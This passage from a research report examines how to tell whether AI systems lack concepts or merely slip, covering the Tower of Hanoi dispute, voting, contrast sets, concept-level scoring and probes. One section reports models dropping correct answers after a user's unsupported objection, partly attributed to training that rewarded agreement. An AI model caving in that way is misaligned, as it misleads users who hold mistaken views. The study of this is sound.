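2. Does it survive more time or search? If a Go program finds the right move by searching longer, or a language model gets the answer by writing out its working, it was short of computation.
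3. Does it survive a change of wording or format? If not, the system may have misread the question or been unable to answer in the required form.
4. Does it appear in related tasks? Someone who doesn't understand evenness should have trouble with pairing up children as well as with classifying numbers. Trouble with only one of these suggests a quirk of that task.
5. Does fixing some cases fix the rest? If a few corrected examples are enough, the system lacked only a fact or a setting. If every new variant needs its own correction, the system is probably learning the cases one by one.

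In the second and third checks, the help mustn't contain the answer. A model that recommends driving after a user tells it the car has to be at the car wash may only be following the hint.

The table applies the checks to five failures from earlier sections. "Yes" always counts towards a missing concept.

| Failure | Systematic? | Survives more time or search? | Survives a change of form? | In related tasks? | Survives partial fixes? | Verdict |
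|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped groups in Go | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Missing concept |
| Nim with seven heaps | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | Missing concept, in one small program |
| Counting identical letters | Yes, beyond some length | Usually | Yes, but the limit moves | Mostly no | Untested | Concept present over a limited range |
| Car-wash question (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Untested | Knowledge present but often unused |
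| Closed freeway lanes | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Probably a missing concept |

KataGo failed repeatedly against the ring, and Sonnet 4.5 failed repeatedly on the car-wash question, so the two cases give the same result on the first check. They differ on the second and third checks. KataGo still lost most games when it searched ten million positions per move, while Sonnet 4.5 usually answered correctly once it had to write down the situation and the task.

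Counting failures are harder to classify. Written reasoning rarely helps, which suggests a more serious cause than answering too quickly. But models that lose count can still keep long running totals and write a program that counts correctly, so they don't lack the concept of counting.

The verdict on freeway lanes is the least secure, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly.

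### The Illusion of Thinking

The checks are most useful when people agree that a system failed but disagree about why. In June 2025, researchers at Apple started such a dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

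The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles but failed on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

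*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the experiment for the failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials.

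The reply also found a plain mistake in the study's use of another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The study included these unsolvable puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

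Apple's team later dropped these puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The mistake doesn't explain the other failures, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

The output limit doesn't explain much either. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. But in the revised version of the Apple study, the first illegal move typically came while the models still had room to continue, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten.

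Two reruns support Apple on this point. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at about seven or eight disks, even though none of their answers was cut off. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

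On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the models in Apple's study. It reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. The strategy is simple, since one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, but the model still had to carry out nearly 200 crossings without a mistake. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

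### Can small slips cause a collapse?

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They predicted that a model following a real procedure would get worse gradually, while one relying on superficial patterns would fail suddenly. They again found abrupt collapses.

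That reasoning doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, because every extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model knows the procedure perfectly but makes a slip on 1% of moves, and any slip ruins the solution. Its chance of success is $0.99^{2^n-1}$:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

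Occasional slips are therefore enough to produce a sudden collapse at about the size where the models failed. Utsho and colleagues give essentially the same formula. They also count an incomplete or unreadable answer as a collapse, so their results don't show whether a model reasoned poorly or ran out of space for its answer.

A 1% slip rate would also put the first error at around move 100 on average, however many disks there were. The early errors that Apple's team cited are therefore good evidence against the output limit as the cause of failure, but not against slips. Asking for a few moves at a time, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did, wouldn't prevent a collapse caused by slips if nobody corrected the errors along the way.

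Apple observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which fits a constant slip rate less well. Individual runs vary a lot, but larger puzzles may also cause more errors per move.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the slip explanation more directly. They asked three models for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. They also gave the models a rule that makes planning unnecessary. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of its last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

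In their model, small errors build up inside the network as it processes a longer task. The largest error has $q$ independent components, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma c$, and the answer is right as long as their combined size stays below a threshold $\tau$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P\left(E_1^2 + \dots + E_q^2 < \tau^2\right), \qquad E_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 c^2)$$

The formula has only two fitted parameters, $q$ and the ratio $\sigma/\tau$. It matched the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi well, and better than a model that assumes an independent chance of error at each step, so the table above is only a rough guide.

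A good fit doesn't prove the cause, since a flexible falling curve can match many sets of results. But the formula can't match everything, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. The formula did fit when the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model otherwise uses different methods for different lengths. If so, its addition errors are more than slips and point to something less general than the school method.

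### Voting as a test for slips

If errors are slips, repeating a step and taking a vote should remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate model call and repeated it until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

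$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If an answer needs a four-vote lead to win and each vote is right with probability $p = 0.99$, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million steps, so a million-step solution has about a 99% chance of being perfect. If $p = 0.4$, the right answer wins only 16% of the time, down from 40% without voting. Voting therefore removes slips but makes an error more frequent if the model already makes it more often than not.

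Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both kinds of error. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong on at most 8% of attempts at any step. On Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping, it got most steps right nearly every time but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting couldn't fix those steps, however many votes the researchers took.

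Even those errors, though systematic on particular steps, don't clearly show a missing concept. The prompt contained the winning strategy, different models failed on different steps, and asking for eight moves ahead instead of one often corrected the mistake. Combining that change with voting raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces on each side from zero to 76%.

The evidence on the Tower of Hanoi points mainly to slips. The errors are scattered, voting removes them, and the models can write a program that solves the puzzle. The program is the weakest evidence, because solutions to such a famous puzzle are common in training data and a model could reproduce one without understanding it.

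Apple's River Crossing results are better evidence of a missing concept. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but usually broke the rules of River Crossing within about five moves. The same rate of slips per move can't explain both results. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing with more pairs are rare on the web. If so, the model had learned how to solve familiar puzzles but not how to check a new set of constraints, which is closer to a missing concept than to a slip. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't settle what the models of late 2026 can do.

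### Would a person pass the same test?

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomed the Apple study but conceded that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that we invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. That is a fair complaint about a product, but it addresses whether the models are dependable rather than whether they understand the puzzle. If failing at eight disks showed that a model couldn't reason, it would show the same about many people.

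The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does). In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that researchers readily suspect a language model of succeeding without the relevant competence, but seldom ask whether a model that fails has it.

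Three things can hide an ability that a model has. The first is a demand of the test that is unrelated to the ability. For example, a model may do badly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, even though it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The second is too little computation, such as when the model has to answer without writing out its working. The third is interference within the network. A small network trained on a form of addition can develop a general method but still make errors because memorised answers interfere with it.

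Unequal conditions can also make people look better than they are. In one earlier experiment, people beat language models at matching subjects with distant verbs in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on harder sentences.

A defender who blames a model's failure on some outside demand should have to name the demand, remove it and show that the failure goes away, as Lampinen did. Otherwise every failure could be explained this way, and no result could ever show that a model lacks a concept.

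Whether a demand is an outside one also depends on the concept being tested. Some models do badly at letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" when the alphabet is scrambled. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had found that models were good at the ordinary version, replied that the scrambled one requires counting positions, which models do poorly without tools. Poor counting may excuse a failure in a test of analogy, but not in a test of counting.

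Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it works differently from a person. A model that adds by an unfamiliar method can still add if the method is general. This fits the definition of a concept in this report. By that definition, KataGo's problem is that its way of judging groups fails on rings, not that it differs from a human player's.

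### Right answers that a model gives up

All five checks start from a failure, but a system can also give the right answer and then abandon it. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, call this "rule fragility" and distinguish it from "rule absence", where the model never works out the right relationship. They used computer-generated scenes, such as a stack of blocks that may or may not tip over, to test models that take both images and text. The program that draws each scene also calculates the correct answers.

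After a model answered, the researchers replied with an unsupported claim and asked again. The last two columns of the table show how often this changed the answer, minus how often the answer changed when they asked again without the claim.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 6% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 36% | 35% |
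| Grok 4.6 | 57% | 11% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 38% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 66% | 53% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 have similar accuracy, but Opus abandoned its right answers about six times as often, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. Changing answers less often isn't always better, though, since Gemini also corrected the fewest of its wrong answers.

The experiment does not fully support the two labels. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right 27% to 41% of the time on the harder questions, so some of the "abandoned" answers were probably lucky guesses that the model had no basis for defending. Some wrong answers may come from misreading the image rather than lacking a rule. The models also ran with little or no written reasoning. Jawaid and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour, not what happens inside the models.

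A model may also change a right answer because its training rewarded agreeing with users. Such a change doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, just as a student who gives in to a teacher can still know the geometry. But having a concept includes being able to use it, and a model that gives up two thirds of its right answers when a user objects is a poor source of advice for anyone with a mistaken view.

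### Does having a concept come in degrees?

According to several verdicts in the table of five failures, a system has part of a concept. Some philosophers would object. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, which implies that someone who can think that Anna is tall, and who has the concept of being hungry, must also be able to think that Anna is hungry. On this view, a person who could apply "hungry" only to Tom wouldn't have the concept at all.

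Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument about neural networks in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and attributed it to thoughts having parts that the mind can recombine. They argued that a neural network might learn the first sentence without the second unless its design gave it the same kind of parts.

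KataGo seems to be a good example of what they had in mind. It detects when a chain of stones is short of liberties, and its network responds differently when a chain closes into a ring, but it fails to combine the two and detect when a ring is short of liberties. The match isn't exact, because Evans's constraint concerns which thoughts someone can have, not which judgements they get right. A person can understand the thought that a ring is in danger and wrongly reject it.

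Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, treat having a concept as having an ability. Abilities usually come in degrees. Someone who can swim in a pool but not in rough sea can swim, but a simple yes or no would leave out the conditions. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5 can reliably count a row of 89 letters but not one of 200.

People don't generalize perfectly either. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. A critic does this when they require near-perfect accuracy from a model but ignore people's mistakes.

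The graded view is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a system, because a user needs to know in which cases it will fail. The stricter view helps testers find those cases. If a system can judge liberties and recognise a ring, it should be able to judge the liberties of a ring, so a tester who follows Evans would try that combination even if it almost never came up in play.

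## Which tests would expose a missing concept?

Physics teachers found decades ago that students can earn good marks without the basic concepts. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test to measure this, with 29 questions about force and motion. The questions require no real calculation, and most physics professors at first thought them too trivial to be informative.

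Most of the wrong options express beliefs that many people hold before they study physics. One is that a heavy vehicle pushes harder on a light one than the light one pushes back. By Newton's third law, the two forces are equal. Four questions offer a version of this mistaken belief as an answer. A student might choose it once by misreading a question, but one who chooses it all four times probably believes it.

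Hestenes and colleagues treat a score of 80% as the threshold for thinking about force in Newton's terms. In the regular introductory course at Arizona State University, the average rose only from 52% to 63%. In regular high-school classes across Arizona, it rose from 27% to 48%, and even at Harvard it was 77% after the regular course. Yet students with moderate scores may do well in ordinary physics exams, because they can solve many of the problems by putting numbers into the right equation.

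In interviews, students who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students who didn't understand it chose the right option quite often, for a wrong reason. Scores below about 80% therefore tend to overstate what a student understands.

A tester could write a similar inventory for an AI system, but good wrong options would be harder to find. Hestenes and colleagues knew from earlier research what students tend to believe. A model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, so testers also need designs that depend less on knowing the misunderstanding in advance.

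### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A contrast set extends the idea of a minimal pair to a larger group of cases. The tester takes one case and makes several small changes, some of which alter the correct answer and some of which don't. Here is an example for a self-driving car in a simulator:

| Scene | Correct action |
|---|---|
| School bus stopped with red lights flashing, children getting off | Wait |
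| The same, with no children in sight | Wait |
| The same, with a driver behind sounding the horn | Wait |
| The same bus parked, lights off and stop arm folded | Pass with care |
| A city bus in the same place | Pass with care |

A car that always waits gets three of the five scenes right, and one that never waits gets two. If the tester gives a mark only for getting all five right, neither car gets it.

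Marking whole groups also penalises slips. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each item right and its errors are independent, it gets all five items in a group right only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. So a low group score doesn't prove that a concept is missing, and the tester has to compare it with the score on single items.

Suppose two systems each get 90% of the items right on a test with 100 groups of five. If the first system's errors are independent, it should get every item right in about 59 groups. The second fails every item in ten groups and makes no other mistakes, so it gets 90 groups fully right. The second system probably lacks some concepts, even though its group score is higher. A group score well above what independent errors would produce is therefore a reason to look at which groups failed.

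Pairs also show how much of a good average comes from favouring one answer. On Li and colleagues' minimal pairs, GPT-5.4 averaged about 80%, but in 31% of the pairs it acted on a requirement that wasn't there, so it got both questions right in at most 69%.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,600 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to ten new grids. The best of the eight open models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the new grids right but solved all ten in only 23.2% of the puzzles.

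If the model's errors had been independent and equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles. If it had either grasped each rule perfectly or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten in 63.5%. The actual result lies between these, so the errors cluster in some puzzles, but the model also often gets a rule partly right or applies it unreliably. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles.

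Some of the grids might have been unsolvable from the examples, although the researchers checked every puzzle by hand. In 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, which suggests that unsolvable grids explain little of the gap.

A contrast set can mislead if an edit changes more than the tester intended. Replacing a school bus with a city bus also changes the vehicle's colour and shape, and the car may respond to those. The tester also has to know which feature matters. Until people suspected that Go programs misjudged rings, they had no reason to write pairs of positions with complete and broken rings.

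### Suites grouped by concept

A tester who can list a task's concepts can write varied items for each one and report the scores separately. ConceptARC, a puzzle collection from 2023, does this for 16 concepts. On the puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues added to it, Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on finding the centre of something, 40% on putting things in order, 36% on telling same from different and 33% on counting.

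A low score for one concept may still come from how the tester built the items. The original counting puzzles typically show the count as separate bars, while the new ones lay coloured stripes over the grid. Mondorf and colleagues think this difference may have made their version harder.

A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. The intended rule in one of the original puzzles was to output the colour in the middle of a row. In the text version, which writes colours as numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the rarest numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer.

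With text input and access to programming tools, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the test grids right, compared with 73% for people who saw them as images. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's right answers. Counting only right answers with the intended rule would lower o3's score to at most 55% and the human score to between 54% and 68%. The human figure is a range because about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers were missing or too unclear to classify.

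The opposite mismatch appeared when o3 was given images. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids but produced the right output for only 29%, so a tester who looked only at outputs would have underestimated how often it recognised the concept.

Checking the rules a model states is imperfect because it takes human judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of a sample. A model may also state a rule it didn't follow, although rule and output matched in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. And an unintended rule isn't exactly a mistake if the examples allow it. Testing each puzzle on ten grids catches many unintended rules without anyone judging the wording, because a rule that works by luck on one grid will usually fail on another.

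*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) sorts 3,500 chess questions into 50 tasks at five levels. In order, the levels cover the rules and reading the board, patterns such as pins and forks, short tactics, judging who is ahead, and choosing the comment that fits a position. GPT-5 with reasoning was the best model, at 79.3% overall. It scored 97% on the first level but only 40% on judging who is ahead, where guessing among the five options gives 20%.

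Chess ratings for language models provide much less detail. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues) estimated an Elo rating of 758 for o3 at its low reasoning setting, using games against a chess engine. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave o3 a rating of 1948. The two ratings aren't comparable because they come from separate pools of players and different settings. In the *ChessArena* pool, a player that chooses its moves at random is rated 1524.

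Such ratings also mix chess ability with the ability to follow instructions. In Kolasani and colleagues' games against a random player, models without reasoning lost 72% of the time because they failed to give a valid reply, and only 3% of the time by checkmate. Even ChessQA doesn't separate abilities completely. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes misread where the pieces stood, and that models scored significantly better when the prompt listed every piece. Some apparent failures at tactics were therefore failures to read the board. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

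A suite's main weakness is that it covers only the concepts its author listed. ChessQA has six tasks on patterns, but none covers fortresses, the drawn positions that chess engines have long misjudged.

### Adversarial search

An adversarial search can find failures that nobody has listed. A person or program tries a case, sees how the system does, and uses the result to choose the next one. Wang and colleagues discovered KataGo's trouble with rings this way.

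How long it takes to find a failure depends on whether near misses provide a clue. Suppose a system fails only when a case has one particular combination of 13 yes-or-no features, out of $2^{13}$, or 8,192, possible combinations. If the system's confidence doesn't change until all 13 features match, the searcher can do no better than guessing at random, which takes about 8,000 tries on average. If the system becomes slightly less confident with each matching feature, the searcher can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that lower confidence, and reach the failure in about 14 tries.

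A tester should therefore report the worst failure found, along with the number of attempts, the computing time and the access the searcher had, such as whether it could read the system's internal activity or only its answers. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a search found nothing because the system is robust or because the tester stopped too soon.

The tester also has to retest each failure on fresh variants of the case, because some failures are random slips. If a system slips at random on 1% of cases and has no other weakness, a search through 10,000 cases will still find about 100 failures, but the system should fail only about 1% of the variants of those cases. A system that fails most of the variants has a systematic problem.

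Even a systematic failure may have little to do with the concept being tested. The first adversary against KataGo won by getting it to pass too early, which revealed nothing about how it judged groups of stones. Someone has to work out what the failures have in common, and the five checks from the previous section can help.

### Testing every small case

When the cases are small enough, a tester can try all of them. Sato's zero-error horizon comes from such a test, and Zhou and Riis's five-heap version of Nim has only 3,840 positions. Within the range it covers, an exhaustive test has no sampling error and includes every rare combination, so the tester doesn't have to guess where the failures are.

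The number of cases grows quickly with the number of digits, though. There are about a million products of two numbers with up to three digits each, and about ten billion with up to five. A tester can check all of the first set but will probably have to sample from the second.

A perfect result on one range of cases also doesn't show that a program will be right outside that range. A program would pass if it stored a table of answers, or if its method failed only on larger cases. For example, a 4-by-4 Go board has about 43 million arrangements of black, white and empty points, and a computer could examine every one. But the board has no room for a large ring of stones with enemy stones both inside and around it, so a program could judge all 43 million arrangements correctly and still lose to such a ring on a full-sized board.

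The test is more informative if the tester increases the size step by step and records how errors begin. Scattered errors that slowly become more common suggest slips, while a sudden run of failures on one kind of case suggests that the system's method doesn't cover such cases.

### Scoring concepts instead of overall ability

Many test items depend on more than one concept, so a wrong answer doesn't immediately show which one is missing. Cognitive diagnosis, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates which concepts a test-taker has from the whole pattern of answers. It starts with a table that links items to concepts, called a Q-matrix, in which 1 means that the item needs the concept:

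| Question | Percentages | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| What is 20% of 50? | 1 | 0 |
| Is 60,318,274 even? | 0 | 1 |
| Can a class of 27 split into pairs? | 0 | 1 |
| If 15% of 180 pupils go on a trip, can they walk in pairs? | 1 | 1 |

A pupil who gets only the first question right probably lacks the concept of parity, and one who gets only the second and third right probably lacks the concept of percentages. Cognitive diagnosis gives each pupil a profile of the concepts they have and lack, whereas an ability model would give each a single number.

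One of the most common versions is DINA, which stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be 1 if test-taker $i$ has concept $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_{jk}$ be the entry in the table for item $j$ and concept $k$. Then

$$\eta_{ij} = \prod_k \alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}}$$

equals 1 only if the test-taker has every concept that the item needs. This is the "and" in the name. The noise comes from two rates:

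$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s_j & \text{if } \eta_{ij} = 1 \\ g_j & \text{if } \eta_{ij} = 0 \end{cases}$$

The slip rate $s_j$ is the chance of getting the item wrong despite having all the concepts, and the guess rate $g_j$ is the chance of getting it right without them.

Take four items that need parity, with $s = 0.05$ and $g = 0.2$, and a test-taker who has any other concepts they require. Somebody without parity gets each one wrong 80% of the time, and somebody with it 5% of the time. Each failure is therefore 16 times as likely if the concept is missing. If the errors are independent, failing all four gives

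$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.05}\right)^4 = 16^4 = 65{,}536$$

to 1 in favour of the concept being missing. Each success is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, times as likely if the concept is present, which gives the other results:

| Right out of four | Odds from these answers |
|---|---|
| 4 | 509 to 1 that the concept is present |
| 3 | 6.7 to 1 that it is present |
| 2 | 11 to 1 that it is missing |
| 1 | 862 to 1 that it is missing |
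| 0 | 65,536 to 1 that it is missing |

These odds multiply the tester's starting odds. If only one system in 1,000 lacks the concept of parity, the odds that a system with four failures lacks it are still about 66 to 1.

The odds of 65,536 to 1 assume that the four failures are independent. If all four questions use the same confusing format, a single misunderstanding could cause every failure. In the worst case, the four failures count as one, and the odds fall to 16 to 1. A tester can reduce this risk by varying the wording, format and task.

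*Force Concept Inventory* summarises a student's grasp of force largely in one score. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) instead uses the DINA model to estimate which learning objectives in introductory physics each student has mastered.

### Concept profiles of language models

Researchers have begun to draw up such profiles for language models. For *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had finance specialists write three questions on each of 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy exam. The researchers then tested 30 models and used a method partly inspired by DINA to estimate each model's mastery of each concept.

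Models that had mastered more concepts weren't always more accurate. GLM4 had mastered 40 of the 70 concepts and got 63% of its answers right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had mastered 33 and got 84% right. If GLM4 got nearly all 120 questions on its 40 concepts right, it must have got most of the other 90 wrong. Its failures may have been that concentrated, but the method infers mastery from patterns shared across models and questions, so it may also have overestimated how many concepts GLM4 had mastered.

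A closer look at Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more convincing. The method classed two concepts as missing, and the model had got all six questions on them wrong. Five auditing experts who didn't know the original labels mostly agreed on which concepts those questions tested.

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to 2,765 models' answers to 903 hard mathematics problems. A program used the text of the problems to group them into 28 skills, and the fitting procedure then revised these assignments where they didn't match the answers. For example, it added equation solving to a problem first listed only under the range of functions.

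The average guess rate was 0.15, but the average slip rate was about one half, meaning that models failed about half the problems for which they supposedly had every skill. At those rates, failing four problems favours a missing skill by only about 8 to 1, rather than 65,536 to 1. The failures are too frequent to be occasional slips, so the 28 skills probably leave out much of what makes these problems hard.

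Liu, Xu and Gu also removed the problems that fewer than 5% of the models had solved, because such problems reveal little about how models differ. That is sensible for their purpose, but it would remove problems that require a concept nearly every model lacks.

A third project, *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), built the table by asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which skills each of 9,523 benchmark questions needed. The researchers merged its 13,276 answers into 100 skills and profiled 3,811 models. The profiles hardly changed when they repeated the training. On unseen questions, their method predicted results slightly less well than a method whose dimensions have no clear meaning, but this seems acceptable in exchange for profiles that people can read.

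Human annotators accepted 83.6% of a sample of the links between questions and skills. If the remaining links are wrong and errors occur independently, about half of all groups of four questions contain at least one that doesn't need the skill. *Beyond Scores* (2026) also links mathematics questions to finer abilities, but it places each ability on a continuous scale. For a model that can apply a concept only over a limited range, a scale fits better than a yes or no.

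### What makes these tests hard to run

Somebody has to list the concepts and link them to test items in a table. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes building this table by hand as the real barrier to using cognitive diagnosis on a large scale. Language models reduce this work, but they are likely to list the concepts that people already write about. A list drawn from a Go textbook would include liberties and eyes, but probably not counting liberties around a large ring. Adversarial search can fill such gaps, since each systematic failure it finds suggests a new entry for the list.

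Published test items can also end up in training data. The eight models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. Leaked answers could explain the gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder, and the models ranked in a similar order on both sets.

Hestenes and colleagues worried similarly about teachers who drill their students in the inventory's answers. Keeping items secret is difficult with AI systems, because a tester who sends questions to a company's model has to trust the company not to train on them.

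New test items help, and Mondorf and colleagues' program can generate thousands of puzzles. But if developers train a model on puzzles from the same program, it may learn the kinds of puzzle that program makes and little else. KataGo's training on known rings had much the same result. At least some test items should come from a source the developers haven't seen.

Adversarial items have a different drawback, in that they may be nothing like the cases that come up in use. If a search finds strange inputs on which the system fails 90% of the time, that doesn't show that users will often see failures. The tester should estimate how often such inputs arise naturally and consider whether anyone would have a reason to create them on purpose.

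Small groups of items give noisy scores. If a system gets 7 of 10 items right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 35% to 93%. Even a system that gets all 10 right could have a true failure rate of 26%. In *SkillEval*, 36 of the 100 skills had fewer than ten questions each.

Testing many concepts at once also produces false alarms. With a slip rate of 5%, a system that has a given concept will fail at least two of four items about 1.4% of the time. A tester who checks 100 concepts and flags every such result should expect one or two false alarms. The tester can then write new items for the flagged concepts and test those again, which is much less work than using large groups of items for all 100.

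### A report card beside the rating

A developer could publish these results next to the single rating. This example is for an imaginary mathematics tutor, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Overall score and case mix | 90% of 1,000 questions, 10 of them on parity |
| Conditions | Written reasoning allowed, no calculator |
| Score by concept, with 95% interval | Percentages 46 of 50 (81–98%), parity 25 of 50 (36–64%) |
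| Whole groups of five right | Percentages 7 of 10, parity 0 of 10 |
| Pattern of errors | Percentages scattered; parity wrong on every odd number |
| Worst case found | Fails 48 of 50 fresh questions about sharing between two people |
| Cost of finding it | 2,000 attempts, using only the tutor's answers |
| Range tested in full | All products up to 99 × 99, no errors |
| Exposure of the items | Written in October 2026, never published |
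| Not tested | Geometry, units of measurement |

The tutor answered every question correctly in seven of the groups on percentages, which is about what random errors would produce at its success rate of 92%. On parity, it appears to answer "even" every time, which earns half the marks when questions are scored singly but none when they are scored in groups that contain both odd and even numbers.

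The card should state the test conditions because using a calculator, writing out reasoning or searching for longer can change the result for one concept and not for another. It should also list the untested concepts, since a reader might otherwise take a missing entry to mean there was no problem.

Combining the entries into a new overall score would bring back the original problem, because somebody would again have to choose the weights. If the entries stay separate, users can apply their own weights. The tutor correctly answers about 90.4% of the questions that don't involve parity. If a tenth of a school's questions involve parity, the school should expect about 86% right overall. A teacher who wants help with a lesson on odd and even numbers should expect 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

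## Can looking inside a system show whether it has a concept?

When a chess program evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces thousands of numbers. If the program detects when it can capture the opponent's queen, some of those numbers should differ between positions where it can and those where it can't. Researchers can look for such differences and change the numbers to see whether the program's moves change too. In principle, this could reveal that a system gets its right answers from a rule that will fail in other cases, before anyone has found such a case.

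### Training a probe

To build a probe for queen captures, a researcher collects many positions, labels each one according to whether the player to move can take the queen, and records the network's activity at one layer. The researcher then fits weights so that a weighted sum of the activity predicts the label:

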